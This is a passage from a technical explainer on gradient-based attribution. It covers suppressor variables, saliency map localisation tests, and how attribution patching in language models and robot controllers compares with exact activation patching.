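The same attack lowers $g$ from 0.65 to 0.30, so the label does not change. At the original input, the slope of $g$ is 1 for the second feature and 0 for the other four, whose values lie in the range around zero where $g$ is flat, so the gradient now marks only the signal. This function illustrates one way robustness can suppress leakage, and the robust networks that Shah and colleagues trained on these data had gradients with the same pattern. They left open how adversarial training suppresses leakage in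 general.

### A feature that carries only noise

Saturation, interactions and leakage all require a network that has to cope with something complicated. A much simpler case causes trouble too. Imagine two microphones, one near a speaker and one near a humming fan:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

Here $z$ is the signal, either 1 or −1, and $\eta$ is the hum. The task is to recover $z$. Since the first microphone picks up both and the second picks up only the hum, the best model subtracts one from the other:

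$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z$$

Its gradient is $(1, -1)$, so a saliency map shows the two features equally bright. But $x_2$ alone gives no information about $z$, so guesses based on it would be right half the time. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable because it is unrelated to the target but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Haufe and colleagues used such examples in 2014 to show that the weights of linear models can be misleading. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) then worked out how popular explanation methods treat suppressor variables.

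The model is linear, so the Taylor approximation is exact everywhere and approximation error can't be the cause. Measuring contribution instead of sensitivity doesn't fix the problem either. If $z = 1$ and $\eta = 3$, the input is $(4, 3)$. With a zero baseline, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all give $(4, -3)$. These scores add up to the output of 1, as completeness requires, but $x_2$ still gets a nonzero score.

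Wilming and colleagues let the noise in the two features differ in strength and be only partly shared. If the noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the best linear model has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

The suppressor can therefore rank above the informative feature. With the variances of 0.8 and 0.5 that Wilming and colleagues use in an illustration, this happens when the correlation exceeds about 0.79.

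Removing features doesn't identify the suppressor either. If the hum in the microphone example has a standard deviation of 3, deleting $x_2$ from the finished model raises its average squared error from 0 to 9, and deleting $x_1$ raises it to 10. If the hum is also normally distributed, retraining on $x_1$ alone gives about 63% accuracy, compared with 100% for both features. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in simulations that SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation and several other methods also failed to reject suppressors.

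Haufe and colleagues proposed a method that does reject them. It replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. For the two microphones, these covariances are 1 and 0.

The model does use $x_2$, however. If the fan's microphone develops a fault and reads 5 instead of 3, the output changes from 1 to −1, and so does the classification. An engineer responsible for the system needs to know that. The gradient $(1, -1)$ is correct as an explanation of the model because it shows this dependence, which the covariance does not.

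Attributing importance to a suppressor is wrong only as an explanation of the data. A doctor who sees the feature highlighted may mistake it for a sign of the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns that advice about which features to change to get a different prediction may also include a suppressor, and that changing it would alter the model's output without affecting the real-world outcome. Sarpong and Commey likewise warn against reading attributions as causal effects, because that reading is valid only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

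Wilming and colleagues judge methods by a criterion under which a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. They call this definition tentative, and it does exclude too much. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent fair coin tosses with values 1 and −1, and let the target be their product. Neither feature alone is associated with the target, so both are unimportant under the criterion, although together they determine the target. The criterion also depends only on the data, so it cannot settle whether a map describes a model correctly.

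Even someone designing a test can easily confuse what a model depends on with where the information lies in the data. To show the need for retraining, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features that shared a common source of noise, only four of which carried a signal. Removing the other 12 before those four made a trained linear model perform much worse, but did not harm a retrained one. They attributed the first result to an error in the deletion test. But in such data, the best linear model generally uses the 12 features to cancel the shared noise. The deletion test therefore correctly measured the original model's dependence on them, while the test with retraining showed where the information lay.

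It is unclear how often suppressors distort real maps, and *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* describes their practical effect as hard to estimate and likely to vary between fields. In photographs, a network might use background brightness to correct for the lighting. A map that highlighted the background would then be accurate but give no information about the class.

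### Larger networks, no better aim

Most of these tests used networks that are small by current standards. If larger networks learned cleaner concepts, their maps might fall on the right regions more often. Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested this in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, using 11 networks with 7 million to 303 million parameters, including two vision transformers. They used chest X-rays with outlined COVID infections, photographs of pets, and X-rays showing pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung).

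Their main measure is the share of a map's highest-ranked pixels that fall inside the outlined region, counting only as many pixels as the region contains. The baseline is a random ranking, which would score about the fraction of the image that the region covers. The table shows the range over the 11 networks.

| Images | Region's share of the image | Raw gradient | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
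|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID X-rays | 18.1% | 25–30% | 20–24% | 20–35% |
| Pets | 29.7% | 32–37% | 33–36% | 31–46% |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 1.4% | 1–3% | 2–3% | 1–2% |

The raw gradient scored slightly above chance on the first two sets. On the COVID images it scored higher than Integrated Gradients for every network, even though Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness and the raw gradient does not. On the pet images the two scored nearly the same.

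Network size made no consistent difference. Cedro and Chlebus ran 90 statistical comparisons between smaller and larger networks of the same family, using five explanation methods and two measures. The largest network did best in 11. In another 31, the differences were significant but a smaller network did at least as well, and the remaining 48 showed no significant difference. Most of the significant effects were tiny. Pretraining on large image collections gave higher scores in 15 of 60 comparisons and did no better than training from scratch in another 15.

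This test, like the localisation contest of 2013, cannot show whether the map or the network caused a low score. On the pneumothorax images, most networks distinguished sick from healthy patients fairly well, yet their maps barely overlapped the outlined regions. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on cues elsewhere in the X-ray. The regions are also so small that a slightly misplaced map loses nearly all of its score. Cedro and Chlebus's study does make it unlikely that a bigger vision model alone will fix a poor map.

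### Looking for a cue that nobody has named

People often use saliency maps to find out whether a network relies on something it shouldn't, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. A researcher who already suspects the tag can check whether the map highlights it, but finding a feature that nobody suspected would be more useful.

Adebayo and colleagues studied that case in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They added artificial cues to training images so that the resulting networks verifiably relied on them, then tested whether explanations would reveal this reliance to a user who didn't know what to look for. The methods they tested, including saliency maps, failed to do so effectively, especially when the cue was something like a blurred background, which has no distinct location for a map to highlight as a visible object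 does.

The maps also indicated reliance on a cue in networks that did not use it. Feature leakage is one way this can happen, since a standard network's gradient can highlight a block that has no influence on the label.

In an earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues showed people attribution maps and asked them to judge whether a model was defective. The participants failed to identify defective models from the maps and relied mainly on the models' predictions. Relying on predictions is sensible when they are visibly wrong, but it can't catch a network that gets the right answer from the hospital's tag.

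## Gradient estimates checked against exact interventions in language models

Nobody knows the correct pixel scores for an image, but researchers who study language models can check gradients against a narrower and firmer standard, the measured effect of replacing one value inside the model. They run the rest of the model again with the new value and record how much the output changes. The gradient gives an estimate of the same change, and the difference between the two is the error of the first-order approximation for that value.

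A language model predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. Every layer then updates the list at each position. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a small network called an MLP, with units much like those of the hand-worked network, processes each position's list separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. At the last position, the model turns the final list into one logit for every token in its vocabulary. These logits serve as the class scores. An activation is any number or list of numbers that the model computes between the embeddings and the logits.

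### One score per token

An embedding has hundreds or thousands of entries, so the input gradient contains that many derivatives for each token, and someone has to reduce them to one score. Let $M$ be the quantity to explain, often the logit of one answer minus the logit of another. (Taking a difference removes any function that is added to all the logits, which was Srinivas and Fleuret's objection to single class scores.) Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give the gradient × input score of token $t$ as

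$$(z_t - z'_t)^T\, \nabla_{z_t} M$$

where $z_t$ is the token's embedding and $z'_t$ is the embedding of a baseline token. Take an embedding of only two numbers, $(2, -1)$, with a gradient of $(0.5, 1.5)$ and a baseline of zero. The products are 1 and −1.5, and the token's score is −0.5. The length of the gradient, another common choice, is about 1.58 and has no sign.

The case for the raw gradient is weaker for tokens than for pixels. A pixel can get slightly brighter, but no token lies between "key" and "keys", so a small step from a token's embedding leads to a point that no text can produce. The gradient is suited to measuring the effect of small measurement errors in an image, but text has no such errors. For tokens, the gradient is useful only as an estimate of the effect of replacing one token with another.

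Text generation adds a difficulty because models produce one token at a time, and each new token has its own set of scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that noise can accumulate across steps and that score distributions can differ substantially between methods. Comparisons of the methods mostly rely on removing tokens. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), for example, masks the top-ranked tokens in prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to compare the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients with newer methods. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes occlusion among the methods it compares across six models, and describes gradient × input as valid under an assumption of infinitesimal change. Deleting words can make a sentence incoherent, so these tests have the same weakness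 as deletion tests on images.

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, used token scores to steer models away from false or toxic answers. They chose Integrated Gradients, with five steps, over the raw gradient. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, removing the tokens with the most negative scores substantially raised the model's preference for the better answer, and removing those with the most positive scores lowered it. This is fair evidence that the signs of the Integrated Gradients scores were informative in these tests. They rejected the raw gradient partly because they believed it lacks both sensitivity and implementation invariance, but it lacks only sensitivity.

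### Replacing one activation

Activation patching measures the effect of a component, such as an attention head or a single MLP unit, with the help of a second prompt. In an example from Hanna and colleagues, the first prompt is "The keys on the cabinet", which a model should continue with "are", and the second is "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on the second prompt and store the component's activation, $a'$.
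2. Run the model on the first prompt and record $M$, for example the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".
3. Run it on the first prompt again, but put $a'$ in place of the component's own activation $a$, let all later layers recompute, and record the change in $M$.

Writing $M(a)$ for the output as a function of this one activation, with everything before it fixed, the exact effect is

$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a)$$

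The second prompt is the baseline. Unlike a black image, it defines the contrast that the result explains, here singular versus plural, and the inserted activation is one that the model computed. The mixture of activations from the two prompts may still be one that no single prompt would produce.

An exact intervention needs a separate run for each component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion MLP units to test in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, treating each unit as separate at every position of a 1,024-token prompt.

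Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, proposed a shortcut called attribution patching. It makes the first-order Taylor approximation at the activation $a$ instead of at the input, so the estimated effect is the gradient multiplied by the change in activation:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M(a)^T (a' - a)$$

Attribution patching applies gradient × input with a baseline to activations inside the network, but it subtracts the input's activations from the baseline's, which reverses the sign. One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives all the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so three passes are enough to estimate the effect of every component.

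The hand-worked network shows where the estimate is exact. Let the first "prompt" be $(4, 1, 2)$, with a score of 13, and the second $(4, 1, 0)$, with a score of 17. One can patch each hidden unit before its ReLU ($a_1$ and $a_2$) or after it ($h_1$ and $h_2$).

| Patched activation | First input | Second input | Exact effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 4 | 2 | −6 | −6 |
| $h_1$ | 4 | 2 | −6 | −6 |
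| $a_2$ | −3 | 5 | +10 | 0 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 5 | +10 | +10 |

Patching $a_2$ and patching $h_2$ have the same effect, but only the estimate for $h_2$ is right. The score is linear in $h_2$, whereas $a_2$ affects the score through a ReLU that is off for the first input. The error depends on the path from the activation to the output, so the estimate for the same unit can be exact at one point and useless one step earlier.

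### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which attribution patching misses important components. One is saturation in attention.

An attention head scores each earlier position by taking the dot product of two lists of numbers, the query at the current position and the key at the earlier one. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Each earlier position also has a third list, the value, and the head outputs the weighted average of these values.

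Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two earlier tokens. On the first prompt, their scores are 6 and 0, so the weight on the first token is $1/(1 + e^{-6}) = 0.9975$. Full attention to that token adds 4 to the difference between two logits, and attention to the other adds nothing, so the head contributes 3.99. On the second prompt, the first token has a different key, which lowers its score to 0. Patching that key into the first prompt reduces the weight to 0.5 and the contribution to 2, so the exact effect is −1.99.

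The slope of the weight with respect to the score is $0.9975 \times 0.0025 \approx 0.0025$. Multiplying this slope by the score change of −6 and then by 4 gives an estimate of −0.06, which is too small by a factor of about 34. The estimate is too small because the softmax is a sigmoid when only one key changes, and the head starts where that sigmoid is nearly flat.

Swapping the two prompts produces the opposite error. The score now rises from 0 to 6 and the slope at the start is 0.25, so the estimate is $0.25 \times 6 \times 4 = 6$. The exact effect is +1.99, and the estimate exceeds even the head's maximum possible contribution of 4.

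Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what follows it. In the example, the recomputed weight changes by −0.4975, and multiplying by 4 gives −1.99, which is exact only because everything after the softmax is linear here. Doing this for all keys and queries takes less computation than two ordinary runs of the model. On Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, many of the components that attribution patching had wrongly ranked low were keys and queries whose replacement changed the attention weights a lot. The fix removed most of these errors.

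### Effects that nearly cancel

A component can affect the output both directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that read what it wrote. Suppose the direct effect is +2.00 and the indirect effect is −1.90, for a total of +0.10. If attribution patching overstates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, it estimates that effect as −1.995 and the total as +0.005, one-twentieth of the true value.

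Kramár and colleagues' remedy repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient that flows through that layer. They add up the absolute values of the estimates and divide by the number of layers minus one. In a 12-layer model, if a component's indirect effect runs through a single later layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 2.00. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten leaves it at 0.005. The final score is $2.05/11 \approx 0.19$, which is nearly twice the true effect but large enough to flag the component. They intended the ranking as a filter, so they then patch the highest-ranked components exactly, which identifies the false positives.

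Of the three components whose estimates the remedy improved most, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as one would expect if direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so two indirect effects may have cancelled instead.

### Averaging gradients between two prompts

Hanna and colleagues applied the idea of Integrated Gradients to connections between components. They blended the embeddings of the two prompts in five proportions, computed the gradient at each blend, and multiplied the average gradient by the change in activation. Because they blended the inputs rather than the activation, five backward passes were enough for all the connections. For the same reason, using more blends is not guaranteed to make the result converge to the exact effect of patching one connection.

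In one of their cases, a single gradient fails completely. A natural measure of a patch's effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output probabilities with and without the patch, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Without any patch, the divergence is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and attribution patching scores every connection in the model as zero, although the gradient is not zero at the blended inputs.

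To compare the methods, they searched for circuits, small sets of connections that are enough to perform a task. A circuit is faithful if the model still does the task when the activations on all other connections come from the second prompt. On six tasks with GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, the averaged gradients found circuits at least as faithful as those from a single gradient. Exact patching sometimes found more faithful circuits than either gradient method. Both gradient methods picked out largely the same components as earlier manual studies, so measuring only that overlap would have hidden the difference in faithfulness.

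### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error of attribution patching and tried to remove its largest part. With $\delta = a' - a$, the expansion continues as

$$\Delta = \nabla_a M^T \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^T H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the activation. Storing $H$ would take far too much memory, but the product $H\delta$ is enough. Differentiating the single number $\nabla_a M^T\delta$ once more gives that product, at the cost of one extra backward pass. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split $\delta$ into $K$ equal steps and recompute both terms at the start of each. If the third derivatives are bounded, the error then shrinks with $1/K^2$.

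The attention head from the earlier example shows what each refinement achieves. The last row uses the average slope at five evenly spaced scores, including the starting score.

| Method | Score falls from 6 to 0 | Score rises from 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | −1.99 | +1.99 |
| Attribution patching | −0.06 | +6.00 |
| One second-order step | −0.24 | +6.00 |
| Five second-order steps | −1.95 | +2.03 |
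| Average of five gradients | −1.39 | +2.58 |

A single second-order step hardly helps, because the curvature is tiny at the flat end of the sigmoid and zero at its midpoint. Five steps give an estimate within about 2% of the exact effect.

Zhang and Wang tested the method on models with up to nine billion parameters, using three kinds of task. In the names task, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. In the facts task, the model has to recall a fact, and in the years task, it has to give an end year later than a given start year. To measure error, they averaged the error over the five attention heads with the largest exact effects and divided it by the range of exact effects.

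| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Average of ten gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not feasible |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Not feasible |

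They had predicted a high error for Pythia-410M on names, a low one for GPT-2 on names, and an intermediate one for Gemma-2-2B on facts. Instead, Gemma-2-2B had by far the largest error, and the other two were close together. The task was a better predictor of error. Attribution patching was off by 15% to 22% on names in all five models tested, and by 42% to 69% on facts. The prediction for Pythia-410M was right in another respect, since a single second-order step overshot so badly there that it doubled the error.

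The facts results are puzzling. Along the straight line from $a$ to $a'$, the average gradient multiplied by $\delta$ equals the exact effect, by the same theorem that makes Integrated Gradients complete. More steps should therefore drive the error towards zero, as they nearly did for GPT-2. But on Gemma-2-2B, two different refinements agreed to within 0.1 percentage points while both remained about 40% away from the exact effect. On Pythia-410M, averaging 35 gradients did no better than averaging ten. The output may change so abruptly somewhere along the line that both methods miss the change, or the exact and estimated calculations may not have replaced quite the same thing. In either case, a smooth second-order term cannot explain all of these errors.

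Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error arises downstream of the patched component. For MLP units, the curvature of the whole remaining network was 2 to 66 times that of the unit's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the local curvature alone produced errors above 750%. Zhang and Wang classify Kramár and colleagues' fix as local, but this result doesn't refute it, because that fix recomputes the softmax exactly instead of approximating it by its curvature. They also left it out of their comparison because it deals with different components.

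Their reliability score divides the size of the second-order term by that of the first-order estimate, and a score above 0.3 marks the estimate as doubtful. On GPT-2's names task, one head in the fifth layer ranked 7th by its exact effect but 27th by attribution patching, which had underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. Its score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. On Pythia-410M, the same threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but 64% of the components it flagged were false alarms. The score can also miss errors. In the attention example, it is about 3 when the head starts on the flat end, but 0 when the head starts at the midpoint, where the estimate is three times too large.

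Zhang and Wang count one backward pass per head for attribution patching, two for one second-order step and $2K$ for $K$ steps. But attribution patching uses a single backward pass for all heads, whereas each correction seems to need its own calculation. Patching one head exactly requires one forward pass, which normally takes less compute than a backward pass. By that count, correcting the estimate for a head takes more compute than measuring the effect exactly, so the correction seems more useful for explaining errors than for saving time.

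### A model without layer normalisation

Layer normalisation was an obvious candidate for the cause of any error that comes from later layers. A language model applies it before most operations, subtracting the mean from a list of numbers and dividing the result by its standard deviation. Both $(3, -3)$ and $(6, -6)$ become $(1, -1)$, so stretching a list has no effect and the derivative in that direction is zero. Patching $(-3, 3)$ in place of $(3, -3)$ moves along this direction. The normalised list flips to $(-1, 1)$, but attribution patching estimates no change.

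Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the suspicion by replacing each normalisation in GPT-2 with division by a fixed number, one at a time, and training the model a little further after each replacement. The model's predictions became only slightly worse. On 480 prompts from the names task, they then compared the estimated and exact effects of patching the residual stream before each layer, where attribution patching was known to do badly.

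Removing layer normalisation did not improve the gradient estimates. Relative to a control model with the same extra training but intact normalisation, the average improvement per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. The removal itself had worked, since the error of a different shortcut, which estimates a head's direct effect on the logits by treating the final normalisation as fixed, fell from 49% to zero. Layer normalisation is therefore probably not the main source of error in the gradient estimates for GPT-2 small, which leaves the softmax in attention and the MLP units as candidates. The result covers one small model and one task, and the extra training may have changed how the model does the task.

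### Learning the error from a few exact measurements

Researchers can measure the errors in gradient estimates without knowing what causes them. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors follow a pattern. On GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and the estimates for the same components were also wrong on new prompts. The errors also tended to share a sign, so averaging over many prompts did not cancel them.

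For a single prompt, the method starts with gradient estimates for all components and makes a limited number of exact measurements, 256 per layer in the main experiments. It first measures a sample drawn evenly from components with large, middling and small estimates. It then adds the median error in that sample to every unchecked estimate and uses the remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

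They compared this with using the same computing time only to measure the largest estimates. On the MLP units of Gemma-2-9B, their method's average error was 17% lower for names, 26% lower for facts and 20% lower for subject–verb agreement. The reductions on Qwen3-32B were between 14% and 18%. When they took the median error from the components with the largest estimates instead of from the even sample, the average error nearly doubled on two of the three Gemma tasks, because those components' errors are not typical of the rest.

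In the same experiments, the amount of correction needed varied widely by task. A researcher who measured the units with the largest estimates would need 32 measurements for subject–verb agreement, 2,416 for names and 5,664 for facts, out of as many as 14,336 units, to bring the total error on a Gemma layer below 1% of the total effect. Facts were also the hardest case for attention heads.

Errors that recur across prompts can also be corrected without measuring anything on the new prompts. On the facts task, adding each component's average past error to its average estimate cut the error by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. But on the names task, the same procedure raised the error by 52% in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because they had measured a component on an earlier prompt only when its estimate there was large, so the recorded errors were not typical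 of that component.

### A robot controller where the estimates fail

Gradient estimates for GPT-2 and related models are imperfect but useful. On GPT-2's names task, for instance, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 most important heads. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, show that this usefulness need not carry over to other kinds of model. They studied two systems that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. In each, a language model processes the image and the instruction, and a second module produces the movement.

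They changed the instructions in five ways: replacing words with synonyms, replacing them with more general terms, reversing directions such as left and right, naming objects not in the scene, and deleting the instruction. They then patched the output of the attention block in selected layers of the movement module and recorded the change in the module's training loss, which compares its predictions with a recorded demonstration. A correlation of 1 would mean that the gradient estimates rise and fall in perfect proportion to the exact effects.

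| Model | Correlation of values | Correlation of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5, without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

Attribution patching approximated the exact calculation very well for GR00T N1.7, but for π0.5 neither correlation was distinguishable from zero. When the instruction reversed a direction, the π0.5 estimates in four layers had the wrong sign. They were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects were clearly negative and up to hundreds of times as large in magnitude. Leaving out the reversed directions improved the ranking a little, so they were only part of the problem.

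Wulff and Cangelosi suspect saturation or a threshold in π0.5, but they did not test for it. The two systems differ in how the movement module receives the instruction and in many other ways, so comparing them cannot identify the cause. The comparison does show that gradient estimates that agree well with exact interventions in one model still need to be checked in another, even when both models do the same job. In π0.5, a researcher who relied on the gradient alone would have reached largely arbitrary conclusions about which layers matter.

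### What a single replacement measures

Even an exact effect depends on the choice of second prompt. If a head responds to the fact that "keys" refers to metal objects, its activation may be the same for "key", and patching it then changes nothing. This zero effect shows only that the head doesn't distinguish these two prompts. The model may still use the head's output, and a second prompt about books could give the same head a large effect.

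Exact patching, like occlusion, changes one component at a time, so if either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, both get a score of zero. A gradient estimate that matched patching perfectly would also give both heads zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe their corrected estimates as information about individual components, to be used alongside tests of how components work together.

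A larger effect also doesn't mean that a component carries more of the relevant information. In the hand-worked network, replacing the whole input raises the score by 4, but patching $h_2$ alone raises it by 10, because $h_1$ no longer lowers it by 6. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found the same thing in language models, using methods that learn which part of an activation to replace. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one learned direction in the final state moved the model's verdict on a film review three times as far as replacing the whole review did. They prove that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can exceed the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the same method to match the effect of the whole replacement instead of rewarding it for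 a larger effect.
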